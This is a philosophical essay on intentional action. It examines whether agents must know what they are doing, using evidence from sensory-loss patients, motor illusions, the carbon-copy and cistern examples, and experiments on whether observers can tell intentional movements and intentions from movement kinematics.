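The causal theorist is therefore right that we can describe the path and speed of an arm without knowing whether anyone is raising it, and that the description can be true of both movements. But Haddock's opponents would still need to show that an action consists of such a movement together with a separate inner event, and the matching films do not show this. Nor can Haddock say that a raised arm must look different because it is a different kind of event. The passenger on the bus may really see the woman's action when her arm goes up, but he might have been just as sure that he was seeing one if a hidden machine had lifted her arm.

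## Numb arms and whether agents must know what they do

The passenger on the bus may be wrong that the woman raised her arm. It is harder to see how the woman herself could be wrong. Anscombe built this difference into her account by holding that people know their own intentional actions without observation. If every intentional action came with such knowledge and no mere movement did, we could use that knowledge to tell them apart without first working out how an intention has to cause a movement.

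The woman might know that she is trying to raise her arm, that she is raising it, and that it is going up. She normally knows all three at once, so an ordinary case can't show whether knowing one depends on knowing another. Landry's patient, whose doctor held his limb still, knew only that he was trying.

### Sensations of position

Five years after *Intention*, Anscombe (1962) returned in *On Sensations of Position* to people's knowledge of where their limbs are, which she said she could equally have called knowledge without clues. Someone in a descending elevator may feel a lightness in the stomach. She can describe that feeling without mentioning the elevator and take it as a sign that she is going down. A woman sitting cross-legged has no such feeling to go by. If you ask what it feels like, she will probably say it feels like having her legs crossed, which only restates her position.

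Anscombe accepted that there can be something to feel when a limb moves. Yin (2020), in *Anscombe on Sensations of Position*, quotes her description of a reflex kick. When Anscombe investigated, she noticed a sensation that began behind the knee and ran a little way down the leg, like an uncomfortable electrical stimulation of the muscle. Before investigating, she might not have known whether the sensation was in the knee or the calf, but she could already say that her leg had kicked, so she was not relying on the sensation to tell.

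Other philosophers have denied that such sensations exist. P. F. Strawson held that no distinctive experience goes with this kind of knowledge, and John McDowell attributes a similar view to Anscombe. McDowell accepts that we feel tingles in a knee but denies that we know where the knee is through any sensation. Yin replies that Anscombe objected only to treating sensations as clues. She wrote in *Intention* that we may know a leg is bent because we have sensations, but not by identifying them.

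Yin's reading fits the medical evidence better. Strümpell's boy had no feeling in his limbs. His doctors bandaged his eyes, carried him about the room and put his arms and legs in strange positions. He suspected nothing, and was astonished when they took the bandage off. So people ordinarily know where their limbs are because of signals the boy had lost, although nobody consults them. These signals can mislead. Vibrating a muscle in a person's arm can make the arm seem to her to be moving when it is still, but she has not misread any clue she could point to.

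The reflex kick also shows that knowing of a movement without clues does not distinguish action from other movement. Anscombe knew without clues that her leg had kicked, but the kick was not intentional. If an agent has some special knowledge of her actions, it must be more than knowledge of where her limbs are. Wittgenstein suggested this in a remark that Teichman quotes. With his face turned away, he simply knew what movement he had made, but if he looked and saw that his arm had not moved, he would be confused and would presumably trust his eyes.

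### Moving a hand without feeling it

Strümpell's boy raised an arm he could not feel, but we have only a short report of what he did. Researchers have spent decades studying a man they call IW. At 19, he had a viral infection that destroyed the large sensory nerve fibers below his neck, and with them his sense of touch, position and movement there. He still feels pain and temperature, and his motor nerves are undamaged.

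At first IW could not control his movements. He taught himself to do so over several years, mostly by watching his limbs and planning each movement. According to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, he has to think even about sitting, and he goes to bed when a head cold clouds his thinking. Haddock, in *Knowledge Aided by Observation*, quotes Anscombe's suggestion that observation is merely an aid in knowing what we are doing, as our eyes are an aid in writing. IW relies on his eyes far more than that, which raises the question of what he can do without them.

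Miall, Haggard and Cole (2017), in *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, strapped IW's forearm into a support and hid it from him. He held a lightweight handle that turned with his wrist. On each trial an experimenter slowly turned the handle to a random angle, lit a target 25 degrees to one side of the center, and asked him to move his wrist to it and say when he had arrived. IW confirmed that he had no idea where his wrist was when he started. He missed by 5.14 degrees on average, compared with 4.8 degrees for people with normal sensation in a very similar study.

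IW thought he had managed the task but could not explain how. He may have done it in two steps, since the recordings show that his wrist often went first to a central position, which he could perhaps reach by tensing opposing muscles together, and then on to the target. When the experimenters told him to go straight to the target, he often failed to do so, and his average error rose to 8.58 degrees.

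IW's case is a fair test, unlike the anesthetized arm, because his hand was numb but still under his control. He was plainly moving it on purpose, so action does not require feeling in the limb. He knew that he was trying to reach the target, and he also seems to have known that he was moving his wrist toward it, although he could not feel it move. But if the experimenter had secretly locked the handle, IW would presumably still have said that he had reached the target. So if he knew that his wrist was moving, that knowledge depended partly on the handle being free to turn.

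A numb arm can also leave clues elsewhere in the body. In *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* (2018), Miall, Kitchen and colleagues asked IW and two women with similar nerve damage to reach for a target while a robot pushed the hand sideways. When a cursor showed them the hand's position, all three learned to correct for the push. Without the cursor they could still tell which way a push went, though it had to be stronger. At similar forces, healthy volunteers could judge the direction from the motion of their heads. Someone who learns this way that a robot is pushing her arm has a clue, and in Anscombe's sense she has observed the push.

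### Feeling a movement that does not happen

The opposite case is a hand that seems to move but doesn't. Gandevia, Smith and colleagues (2006) produced this in six healthy people, in *Motor commands can produce sensations of displacement of the hand*. Each person's right hand rested in a frame that could turn about the wrist, with the fingers held straight. With the left hand, the person moved a pointer to show where the right hand seemed to be. A cuff around the right upper arm then cut off the blood supply until the right hand was paralyzed and had lost all feeling except pain from a pinch.

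Before the paralysis, pressing against the frame hardly changed where people thought the hand was. The average shift was 2.4 degrees when they tried to bend the wrist and 5.4 degrees when they tried to extend it. Once the hand was paralyzed and numb, it seemed to shift by 21.1 degrees when they tried to bend the wrist and by 30.5 degrees when they tried to extend it, although it had not moved.

Walsh, Gandevia and Taylor, in *Phantom hands*, describe a follow-up experiment from 2010 in which people felt the hand moving continuously, rather than just taking up a new position. It seemed to move farther when they tried for longer, and both farther and faster when they tried harder. The numbness matters because a tensed muscle in a healthy arm sends back its own signals, as *Trying to Move Your Unseen Static Arm Modulates Visually-Evoked Kinesthetic Illusion* acknowledges about its own results.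 *The contribution of motor commands to position sense* reports that the illusion appeared at the wrist but not at the elbow, so different parts of a raised arm may behave differently.

These results count against James, who thought that the outgoing command contributes no sensation and that an illusory movement is only a vivid idea of the movement. He could still reply that a person who tries harder has a more vivid idea. Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010), in *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, make this reply harder to accept. They blocked the nerves of an arm or a leg and stimulated movement areas of the brain with a magnetic coil, and people felt movement in a limb that stayed still. The stimulation caused the feeling, so people did not first have to form an idea of the movement or decide to make it.

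The volunteers in Gandevia's experiment knew they were trying to move the hand, and they felt it move, but it did not. The feeling that a hand is moving can therefore come from the effort to move it, so it is not independent evidence that the effort succeeded. The volunteers need not have been deceived, since someone who knows her hand is paralyzed can feel it move without believing that it has, just as a stick in water looks bent to people who know it is straight. Landry's patient did believe that he had moved, since he had no reason to doubt it.

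### Corrections that nobody notices

People can be wrong about what they are doing even with a healthy arm. In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) asked people to draw a line straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right, so people had to steer the hand the other way to make the line look straight.

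They did this consistently. But when the experimenters asked which way the hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had strayed. Nine of the thirteen were wrong even about the direction. The participants did no better when they answered by drawing a line with their eyes closed.

Later researchers have repeated the basic finding with other tasks. In *Agents’ awareness of visuo-motor incongruency determines changes in haptic sensitivity*, Kloss and Kunde (2026) had people move a dot in a circle by drawing circles with a pen they could not see. Partway through some trials, the dot began to move up to 72.5 percent farther than the pen. People drew smaller circles to compensate, even when they had not noticed the change. When they had noticed the change, they were better at feeling a faint vibration on the moving hand. Noticing the mismatch may have drawn their attention to the hand,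 though people who were already attending to the hand may also have been more likely to notice the mismatch.

How large a deviation people overlook depends on the task.

- For Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026), in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, people steered a cursor with a joystick or by leaning with the whole body. They accepted a deviated path as their own half the time at 26.8 degrees with the hand and 22.0 degrees with the body. People who missed large deviations in one task tended to miss them in the other.
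- *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories* gives 14.7 degrees for people walking toward a target in virtual reality.
- In *Exploring the time window for causal inference and the multisensory integration*, the cursor's path turned by up to 17.5 degrees at random. Nobody had warned the participants, and none of them reported noticing it when interviewed afterward.

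Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate. This seems too strong given a later experiment. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (2021), Pereira, Skiba and colleagues asked 31 people to steer a cursor with a joystick, say whether the computer had bent its path, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.69 when people wrongly said there was no deviation and 4.63 when they rightly said so. Their confidence also fell as the cursor strayed farther, so they had some information about a deviation that they did not report. But they could see the cursor throughout, and much of this information concerned the cursor's errors, so the result does not show that they knew where their hands were going.

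A defender of Anscombe can accept these corrections. If you ask one of Fourneret and Jeannerod's subjects why he is moving his hand to the left, he will say that he wasn't aware he was. He is intentionally drawing a straight line, but not intentionally moving his hand to the left. In *Recalibration of hand position sense during unconscious active and passive movement*, Abdulkarim and Ehrsson (2017) had participants watch a live video of one hand, and an illusion led them to move the real hand 8 cm to the side without knowing it. They moved the hand themselves, but they did not intentionally move it to the side.

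The corrections are more awkward for philosophers who think that an agent knows her bodily movement best and learns about everything beyond it by looking. The people at the tablet knew that they were producing a straight line but were wrong about how their hand was moving to produce it. So an agent's knowledge of what she is doing isn't more secure just because it concerns something closer to her body.

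| | Is the person trying to move the hand? | Is she moving it? | What does the hand seem to her to be doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IW's hidden wrist | Yes | Yes | Nothing she could feel, though she believes it reaches the target |
| A numb, paralyzed hand | Yes | No | Moving the way she is trying to move it |
| A hand drawing a tilted line | Yes | Yes | Moving closer to straight ahead than it really is |

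The people in all three experiments seem to have known that they were trying. But the experimenters had told them what to try and assumed that they knew, so the experiments did not test whether people can be wrong about whether they are trying.

### The carbon copier

Davidson gave an example of someone who does not know what he is intentionally doing. A man writes on a stack of paper with carbon sheets in between, pressing hard because he wants ten legible copies. He doubts that the pressure will reach the last sheet. If it does, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Davidson said the man knows only that he is trying.

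The man also knows that he is writing and that he is pressing hard. His case is therefore a problem for the claim that an agent must know he is doing each thing he does intentionally, but not for the claim that he must know he is doing at least one of them.

Michael Thompson replied in 2011 that Davidson had confused an action in progress with a finished one. A man can be making ten copies even though this attempt will leave the last sheet blank. In an ordinary office, he would check the last sheet and write the page again if he had to. He can know that he is making ten copies without knowing that he will have made them when he lifts his pen. If he has only one chance and success is a matter of luck, Thompson thinks he is more like someone who wins a lottery, which nobody does intentionally.

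This works for the man who can try again, but many cases fall between his and the lottery. A good basketball player may make four in ten of her long shots. With one second left in a game, she has one chance and does not know that the ball will go in. If it does, she has made the shot intentionally, because she was aiming at the basket and the ball went in through her skill. Someone practiced at making carbon copies, with one sheet of carbon paper left, could be in the same position.

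John Schwenkler raised a different difficulty for the reply in his 2019 guide to *Intention*. A man is pumping water to fill a cistern, but he suspects a break in the pipe and is not sure that the water is getting there. If the pipe is in fact sound, he is filling the cistern on purpose. Pointing out that he has not finished doesn't help, because if the pipe were broken, he would not be filling the cistern at all. So his doubt is about what he is doing now, and no later correction would turn it into knowledge of what he was doing all along.

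It is more natural to say that the man is already filling the cistern intentionally before he has made sure of the pipe, and that when he is told the pipe is sound, he finds out that he was succeeding. Thompson's defenders could say that he is only trying to fill it until he has made sure. But then telling him would make his pumping an intentional filling of the cistern, even though his movements, his purpose and the flow of the water stayed the same.

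### Gradual change

These examples depend on our judgments about unusual agents. In *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* (2020), Juan Piñeros Glasscock argued instead from a general feature of knowledge, adapting Timothy Williamson's argument about feelings such as feeling cold. A man with a numb arm can illustrate the argument. He is intentionally holding the arm up with his eyes shut. Like Strümpell's boy, he tires without noticing, and the arm eventually sinks while he remains just as confident that he is holding it up. Nothing else supports the arm, so for as long as he holds it up, he does so intentionally.

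1. Suppose that anyone who holds up an arm intentionally knows that he is holding it up.
2. A person knows something only if he could not easily have been wrong about it. So if this man knows at one moment that he is holding up his arm, and is just as confident a hundredth of a second later, he must still be holding it up then.
3. At the start he is holding it up intentionally. By step 1 he knows it, and by step 2 he is still holding it up a hundredth of a second later.
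4. We can repeat this reasoning for every hundredth of a second that follows, so he never stops holding it up.
5. But he does stop. So we must give up step 1 or step 2.

Piñeros Glasscock gives up step 1. Someone might object to step 2 that an agent's knowledge differs from a thermometer reading because he makes true what he knows. That fairly describes most actions, but it does not help in the last moment before the arm begins to sink. The man's confidence no longer depends on whether he is succeeding, since it will be just as high when he has failed.

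The argument shows only that there are exceptions near the point where an action fades out, but Anscombe's followers had claimed there could be none. The argument also applies to trying, which can fade gradually too, as when someone falls asleep while trying to stay awake. So we can't assume that people always know even that they are trying.

In *Intentional Action Without Knowledge* (2020), Romy Vekony, Alfred Mele and David Rose gave non-philosophers short stories about skilled and habitual actions in which the agent does not know, or is not aware, that he is doing some particular thing. For various stories, most readers said that he was doing it intentionally.

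This is some evidence about the ordinary use of "intentionally", and it makes the knowledge requirement harder to present as common sense. But Anscombe may use the word differently from ordinary speakers. Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that most people say a company chairman harmed the environment intentionally when he foresaw the harm and did not care. Anscombe would not have said so, as is clear from her remarks about the man at the pump who is only doing his job. The survey shows that her account does not fit everyone's use of the word, which she could accept. The cistern case is a greater problem for her because the man in it has a clear answer to her question "Why?"

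### Three weaker claims

One way to save a connection between action and the agent's point of view is to require belief instead of knowledge. That change alone doesn't help with the copier, who does not believe that he is making ten copies. Kieran Setiya proposed that there must at least be something a person is doing intentionally and believes he is doing, such as writing. But Setiya also saw that a case of paralysis could be a problem for this proposal. Suppose a woman recovering from a stroke has a numb arm, shuts her eyes and tries to raise it. She thinks she will probably fail, but the arm goes up. She has raised it on purpose, but while it rose she did not believe that she was raising it, and she was not doing anything simpler in order to raise it. Setiya responded by requiring only that she be more confident than she would otherwise have been. That may be true of her, but a slight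 rise in confidence is much weaker than the authority that seemed to distinguish her from the passenger on the bus.

Another way is to require only that agents know they are trying. The copier, the man at the cistern and the woman recovering from a stroke all know this, and so did nearly everyone in the experiments. Apart from cases in which the trying itself fades, this is the most secure of the three things an agent might know. It is also the least informative, because Landry's patient knew he was trying even though his limb never moved. On Hornsby's early theory, a successful trying *is* the action, so if a woman succeeds in raising her arm and knows that she is trying, she knows about an event that is her raising of it, though she may not know that it is a raising.

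The third way to weaken the claim is to say that agents *normally* know what they are doing. This fits Anscombe's remark that mistakes about what one is immediately doing have to be exceptional. Piñeros Glasscock defends a version of it by comparing action with sight. Seeing normally gives people knowledge of what is in front of them, and this is no accident, although someone can see a thing without knowing that she does. Similarly, the ability to raise an arm may include usually knowing when one is using it. This is the most plausible of the three claims, but it can't decide individual cases, because what agents normally know doesn't settle whether a particular person who is unaware of raising her arm is doing so intentionally.

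### Inferring what one is doing

Sarah Paul argues in *How We Know What We're Doing* (2009) that agents normally know what they are doing by inferring it from what they intend. For example, a woman knows that she intends to raise her arm now, that her arm is healthy, that nothing is holding it down, and that she usually does what she intends in such circumstances. She concludes that she is raising it. The inference need not be conscious, and she need not look at her arm or rely on any feeling in it, so her knowledge will seem to her to have no source.

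This explains IW's success at the hidden target very well. He knew where he meant to put his wrist, and he had more than twenty years of experience of how his body responded to his intentions. It also explains the mistake of Landry's patient, who made the same kind of inference without knowing that his doctor had interfered. At the tablet, people intended to draw a straight line, saw a straight line and concluded that their hands had moved straight.

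Anscombe would say that Paul has turned practical knowledge into a prediction. Wittgenstein's gymnastics pupil would then know what she was doing much as someone who watches metals react with acids knows how they react, except that her evidence would be an intention. Anscombe would also ask how Paul can explain a mistake in performance. If a woman means to press Button A and presses Button B, it seems wrong to say that she reasoned badly about what her finger would do.

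Paul can answer the second point by separating two mistakes. The woman's finger failed to carry out her intention, which was a mistake in performance, and she also formed a false belief about what she was pressing. The first point is harder, because the inference has to start from an intention the woman already knows she has. If she had to observe or infer that intention, she would be in a spectator's position. Paul thinks people know what they intend by deciding it, so this one part of the agent's knowledge does come from her being the one who acts.

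This is a weaker view than Anscombe wanted, but it is about as much as the evidence supports. A woman with a healthy arm can also tell whether her intention is succeeding from signals in her muscles and joints, and often by seeing her arm. Paul's inference explains what she can know without these, and it is only as reliable as her assumptions about her arm. So if you ask someone with his eyes shut whether he is raising his arm, his sincere answer is better evidence of what he is trying to do than of what his arm is doing.

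## Telling an intentional movement by watching it

An observer can see someone's arm moving and has to judge whether the person is moving it. In §4 of *Intention*, Anscombe thinks that if you want to say some true things about a man's intentions, you have a good chance of succeeding if you simply say what he is doing, because most of the descriptions that come to mind first will be of things he intends. Anyone who walked in while Anscombe was working would have said first that she was sitting in a chair and writing, not that she was affecting the acoustics of the room, though that was also true.

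This seems right about everyday life, but it doesn't explain how observers recognize an intentional movement. They might rely on the movement itself, its surroundings, or the fact that most of what they see people do is intentional.

### Inferring intentions and seeing them

Courts often treat intentions as hidden. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff discusses judges who hold that a jury must infer what an accused person intended from what he did and said, since nobody can look into his mind. Duff traces this view to dualism, the doctrine that a private mind is connected to a public body. Materialists can also hold that intentions are hidden, since witnesses do not see brains either. On this view, a witness strictly sees only what the behaviorist Clark Hull called "colourless movements", such as a hand coming into contact with a face, and infers the rest.

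Duff doubts that such an inference would be reliable. A doctor can infer measles from a rash because other doctors have often found the virus in people with similar rashes. But on the dualist's view nobody has ever observed another person's intention alongside that person's movement, so I would have to generalize from a single case, my own. That would be like expecting a red-haired man to attack me because the only other red-haired man I had met did.

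Duff also doubts that we could state the evidence. If Ian is buying a ticket to London, I can easily infer that he means to go there, but buying a ticket is already an intentional action. If I described only the motions of his hand and the sounds he makes, I could infer very little. It takes effort to see people this way, and Duff thinks that someone who does so has adopted a new way of looking at them, rather than uncovered the evidence she was using all along.

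His last argument is that intentions can't be separate states that happen to accompany movements, because we cannot conceive of a world in which people never do what they intend. This is close to Melden's argument about the driver, and Davidson's reply about descriptions also applies to it.

Duff concludes that we see people's actions and see their intentions in them. If Ian punches Pat in a pub, a witness sees him hit her. The witness could be wrong about Ian's intention, because he may have been demonstrating a boxer's left hook and hit Pat by accident. To find out, we would consider what led up to the blow, what Ian would have counted as success, and what he would have done if Pat had stepped back. Duff allows that this can involve inference, but he thinks we infer a wider pattern of action from what we saw Ian do.

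Bierson and Schwenkler, in *What Is the Bearing of Thinking on Doing?*, find a similar view in Anscombe. Suppose you look out of a window and see someone take letters from your neighbor's mailbox. He may be stealing them, or your neighbor may have asked him to collect her mail. Bierson and Schwenkler argue that you saw a theft or a favor, and not only some physical happenings, even though you can't tell which it was from the window. Similarly, someone who mistakes a flash mob on a beach for a wedding has still witnessed a flash mob.

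This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we must have seen only a movement if we can be mistaken about an action. But Duff's argument about evidence is weaker as an account of how seeing works. People can recognize a friend by her walk without being able to say what is distinctive about it, even though their brains may be using the angle of her knees.

In *Visually Perceiving the Intentions of Others* (2017), Helton uses evidence from psychology to argue that we sometimes literally see intentions. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a box. Most viewers said that the large triangle was chasing the smaller shapes, and people find it hard to describe the film in purely geometrical terms even when asked to.

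1. Viewers experience the smaller shapes as fleeing.
2. They know that shapes on a screen cannot flee.
3. This knowledge does not weaken the experience, even for researchers who have watched the film countless times.
4. Thoughts can give way to contrary evidence, but some visual illusions cannot. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing different ways go on looking unequal after you have measured them.
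5. So viewers see the shapes as fleeing, and do not merely think that they are.
6. Fleeing involves an intention to get away. A jogger with a squirrel running after her is not fleeing from it if she has not noticed it.
7. So viewers see the shapes as having an intention.

Helton takes seriously the rival view that the viewers have a very quick, automatic thought. For example, if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, most people first think that a hundred machines would take a hundred minutes to make a hundred. The right answer is five minutes, and people can correct themselves once they see why, but the shapes continue to look as if they are fleeing.

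She claims this only for the intentions involved in activities such as chasing, fleeing, fighting and hiding. For example, her young nephew sometimes runs away from her because he wants her to catch him and tickle him. On her argument, we could see that he is trying to get away, but not that he hopes to be caught. Spaulding, in *On Whether We Can See Intentions*, objects that the claim that we see intentions is either banal or highly implausible, depending on what "intention" means. According to Helton, Spaulding allows that we might perceive the intentions that guide a person's movements, but no others.

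The triangle in the film isn't chasing anything, so viewers who see a chase are wrong. Their mistake is the most important fact about the film for telling a raised arm from one that merely rises. Even if people see intentions, and even if Steward is right that they see actions, an arm could look exactly as if its owner were raising it when she was not.

### A falling arm in numbers

Physics can show how much there is to see in the movement itself. Suppose a nurse holds a patient's limp arm straight out at shoulder height and then lets go. As an idealization, treat the arm as a uniform rod 0.65 m long that turns freely at the shoulder, and ignore the air. Let θ be the angle through which the arm has dropped, θ″ its angular acceleration, L the arm's length, m its mass, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Then

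(1/3)mL²θ″ = (1/2)mgL cos θ + τ.

The first term on the right is the turning force of gravity. The second, τ, is the turning force from everything else, including the shoulder muscles and the nurse's hand. It is negative when it holds the arm back.

Once the nurse lets go, τ is zero. The mass then cancels out, so a heavy arm falls as fast as a light one of the same length. Conservation of energy gives the arm's angular speed ω at each angle:

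ω² = (3g/L) sin θ.

When the arm is vertical, sin θ is 1 and the fingertips move at √(3gL), or about 4.4 m/s. Adding up the times for each small part of the turn gives a total of 2.62 × √(L/3g), or about 0.39 seconds.

Suppose a healthy woman lowers her arm from the same position over one second. In a standard model of smooth arm movements, she has lowered it by 90° × (10t³ − 15t⁴ + 6t⁵) after t seconds.

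| | Limp arm falling | Arm lowered over one second |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach vertical | 0.39 s | 1.00 s |
| Angle covered in the first half of that time | About 24° | 45° |
| Greatest fingertip speed | 4.4 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
| Where the fingertips move fastest | At the bottom | Halfway down |
| Fingertip speed at vertical | 4.4 m/s | Zero |

Both hands trace the same quarter circle, but their timing differs so much that an observer can tell them apart without instruments. The limp arm keeps speeding up and swings past the vertical, while the woman's arm slows down and stops.

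If the woman instead lets her arm drop on purpose and relaxes her muscles completely, τ is zero for her too. The same equation then describes her arm and the patient's, and both start from the same position, so they fall in the same way. A camera taking a thousand pictures a second would record the same motion for both. From either recording we could calculate that nothing was holding the arm up, but not whether an injection had blocked the nerves or the person had decided to let go.

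The same problem arises when τ is not zero. If the nurse lowers the limp arm smoothly over one second, she supplies the same turning force that the woman's muscles supply when the woman lowers her own arm in the same way. We can calculate the size of the force from the movement, but we can't tell who supplies it.

Real arms bend at the elbow, their weight is not evenly spread, their muscles take time to relax, and a healthy woman may catch her arm before it slaps against her leg. A limp arm may therefore fall slightly differently from one dropped deliberately. But these differences would depend on how quickly and completely the arm lost its support, and a nurse could imitate a relaxing muscle by drawing her hand away gradually.

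Pacherie, in *Perceiving intentions*, argues that intentional bodily movements have observable characteristics that distinguish them from other bodily motions. This is plausible for most movements people make with their muscles. Deliberately letting the arm drop is an exception, at least for someone who can see only the arm.

### Lifting a box

A film of the whole body gives an observer more information. Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, filmed someone lifting and carrying a box so that the person and box appeared only as 21 bright patches. Twenty-six observers judged how heavy the box was. According to Bingham (1987), in *Kinematic Form and Scaling*, their judgments had good accuracy, though before each block of five trials the experimenters had shown them a sample lift and told them the correct weight.

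Runeson and Frykholm went on to study expectation and deception in a 1983 paper. *Using kinematics to perceive expectations and deception* (2025) describes both experiments. In the first, actors who knew the weight of a box walked up to it, and the film stopped just before they lifted it. Observers then judged the weight. Three got every weight right, and two more made only one mistake each. The observers can only have been responding to how the actors prepared to lift.

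In the deception experiment, observers watched actors lift a 4 kg box as if it weighed 6.5, 11.5 or 19 kg, and also watched honest lifts of those three weights. They detected the faking more often when the pretended weight was greater. When they judged that a lift was fake, they estimated both the real weight and the pretended one. Their estimates of the pretended weight rose with the weight the actor had in mind. Their estimates of the real weight were too high but stayed roughly constant.

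Runeson and Frykholm explained this by the need to balance. A lifter can choose to raise a light box slowly, but she will fall over if she leans back as far as a heavy box would require. Bingham calls the observers' accuracy in this experiment fair and notes that slow lifts did make the box look heavier.

To remove the balancing movements, Bingham filmed three people lifting weights with one arm while they kept their backs flat against a wall and rested the elbow on a block. The way the weight's speed changed during the lift gave observers only limited information about how heavy it was.

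A standing person has to balance the weight of an outstretched arm. A woman who is about to let her arm drop may adjust her posture just beforehand, which a patient could not do if the nurse holding up his arm let go without warning. So films of their whole bodies might differ even if films of their arms did not. But if the nurse counts to three, the patient may also brace himself, and his posture would then be evidence only that he expected his arm to fall.

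### To drink or to pour

Other researchers have asked whether people can see what a movement is for before it is finished. Movements often look different depending on their purpose. *The visible face of intention*, a review of such research, describes an early experiment in which people's hands spent longer slowing down when they picked up a disk to fit it carefully into place than when they picked it up to throw it.

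Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, recorded 17 people reaching for a bottle to drink from it or to pour water into a glass. They measured 16 features of each reach, such as the height of the wrist and the speed of the hand. A statistical classifier then assigned 92.3% of the movements to the right intention.

Human observers did much worse. They watched clips that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, and said whether the person was going to drink or pour. In Cavallo and colleagues' first experiment, which used the 100 clips most typical of the two intentions, observers did modestly better than chance. Given a random clip of each kind, an average observer would have rated the pouring clip as more like pouring about 61% of the time. When new observers watched all 256 clips from the half of the recordings that the 100 came from, they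 did no better than guessing.

The researchers also worked out which features observers were using. The most important was the height of the wrist 70% of the way through the reach. When it was below about 14 cm, people tended to say the person was going to pour. The researchers then chose 100 new clips in which such features should lead observers to the right answer, and a third group did considerably better. This is good evidence that people can judge what someone intends from the way their hand moves, but much weaker evidence that they usually can, since they succeeded only when the researchers had selected the clips.

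Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, used more natural scenes. Their clips showed the whole upper body of someone reaching for a cup, as if seen from across a dinner table. Observers had to say whether the actor would drink from the cup or move it. The clips used four actors and four cups, and a hat hid each actor's eyes so that observers couldn't follow their gaze. A small first experiment found a faint sign that observers could tell the two intentions apart. The researchers then registered their plan in advance and tested 50 new people, and the results gave strong evidence that observers could not. The researchers did not measure the movements, so these reaches may have contained too little information for anyone to use.

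The table includes two further experiments with people reaching to drink or to pour.

| Experiment | What observers watched | Correct answers (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cavallo and colleagues, unselected clips | Single reaches | 51.9% |
| Cavallo and colleagues, most readable clips | Single reaches | 67.7% |
| *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* | Single reaches | 74% for drinking, 73% for pouring |
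| Patri, Cavallo and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Disruption of the Inferior Parietal Lobule Impairs the Ability to Attribute* | Pairs of reaches, one of each kind | About 57% |
| Rutkowska and colleagues, first experiment | Single reaches for a cup | 50.8% (median) |
| Rutkowska and colleagues, second experiment | Single reaches for a cup | 46.9% |

Some people are also harder to read than others. *Doing It Your Way* found that observers had more trouble with some people's styles of reaching to pour. Someone who has eaten breakfast with the same person for years may therefore do better than a stranger in a laboratory. But the experimenters had told their observers that there were only two possible intentions, whereas a person watching a stranger in a café has to think of the possibilities herself.

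### Disrupting the parietal lobe

Patri and colleagues tried to find out which parts of the brain people use to do this. They applied magnetic pulses for 40 seconds to temporarily reduce activity in the left inferior parietal lobule, an area toward the back of the brain and above the ear. Sixteen people then watched pairs of reaches and said which one was for drinking, or which was for pouring. They were right slightly more often than chance without stimulation, but not after stimulation of the parietal area. The same pulses over a frontal area made no significant difference.

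Another 19 people watched the same clips and judged in which one the wrist rose higher. They were right about 82% of the time, and stimulation had little effect on their accuracy. This might have been because the wrist task was easier, so the researchers also compared the hardest wrist judgments with the easiest intention judgments. They found the same contrast.

The experiment shows that judging the height of a wrist and judging what a hand is about to do depend partly on different processes, but either could still be a kind of seeing. It doesn't establish that these people still saw the movement and had lost only the ability to infer an intention from it, as the view that Duff rejects would suggest. Brain damage can also take away a person's color vision and leave her able to see shapes, and nobody concludes from this that the rest of us infer colors from shapes. The effect was also small,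 since people had been only a little better than chance to begin with.

Studies of the frontal area disagree. The commentary *Understanding intentions from actions* describes experiments by Tidoni and colleagues, who found that frontal stimulation made people worse at telling honest actions from deceptive ones. In 2022, *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* reported that people were slower and less accurate in judging actions after frontal stimulation than after stimulation at the top of the head. According to its title, such areas help people recognize what someone is doing but not why. These experiments used different tasks, and "intention" covered both what a hand would do next and whether a person was being honest.

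### The surgeon and the murderer

Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod argued in 2005 that the same movement can serve opposite intentions. They imagined Dr. Jekyll, who operates on patients to cure them, and Mr. Hyde, who makes exactly the same movements with a scalpel to hurt people. Someone who saw only the hand and the scalpel could not tell which man she was watching.

One reply is that two people with different intentions rarely move in exactly the same way. Cavallo and colleagues found differences between reaching to drink and reaching to pour that many researchers had assumed did not exist. But the objection applies even if such matches are rare. If Hyde trained as a surgeon and has a steady hand, his movements might match Jekyll's so closely that no observer could tell the difference.

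A better reply is that people rarely see only a hand and a scalpel. Jekyll is in an operating room with an anesthetized patient and nurses. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that an observer uses the surroundings to narrow the possible intentions before the movement begins, then uses the way the person moves to choose among those left. For example, a glass beside a bottle makes pouring more likely, but the person might still drink from the bottle.

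Context often includes things that happened earlier or somewhere else. Duff discusses a woman, Mrs. Hyam, who poured petrol through another woman's letterbox and set light to it. A passer-by would have seen her do this. To discover that she meant to frighten the other woman into leaving town, we have to know about the relations between the two women and a man, Mr. Jones, and about the precautions Mrs. Hyam took against being noticed, none of which was visible at the front door. Surroundings can also mislead, since Hyde might work in a hospital.

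Jacob and Jeannerod's objection does little to undermine Anscombe's remark in §4. Jekyll and Hyde are both cutting someone open on purpose, and an observer who says so is right about either of them. She could go wrong only in saying what the cutting was for. The two falling arms are a harder case, because the same movement is intentional for the woman who lets her arm drop but not for the patient.

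### Whether there is an intention at all

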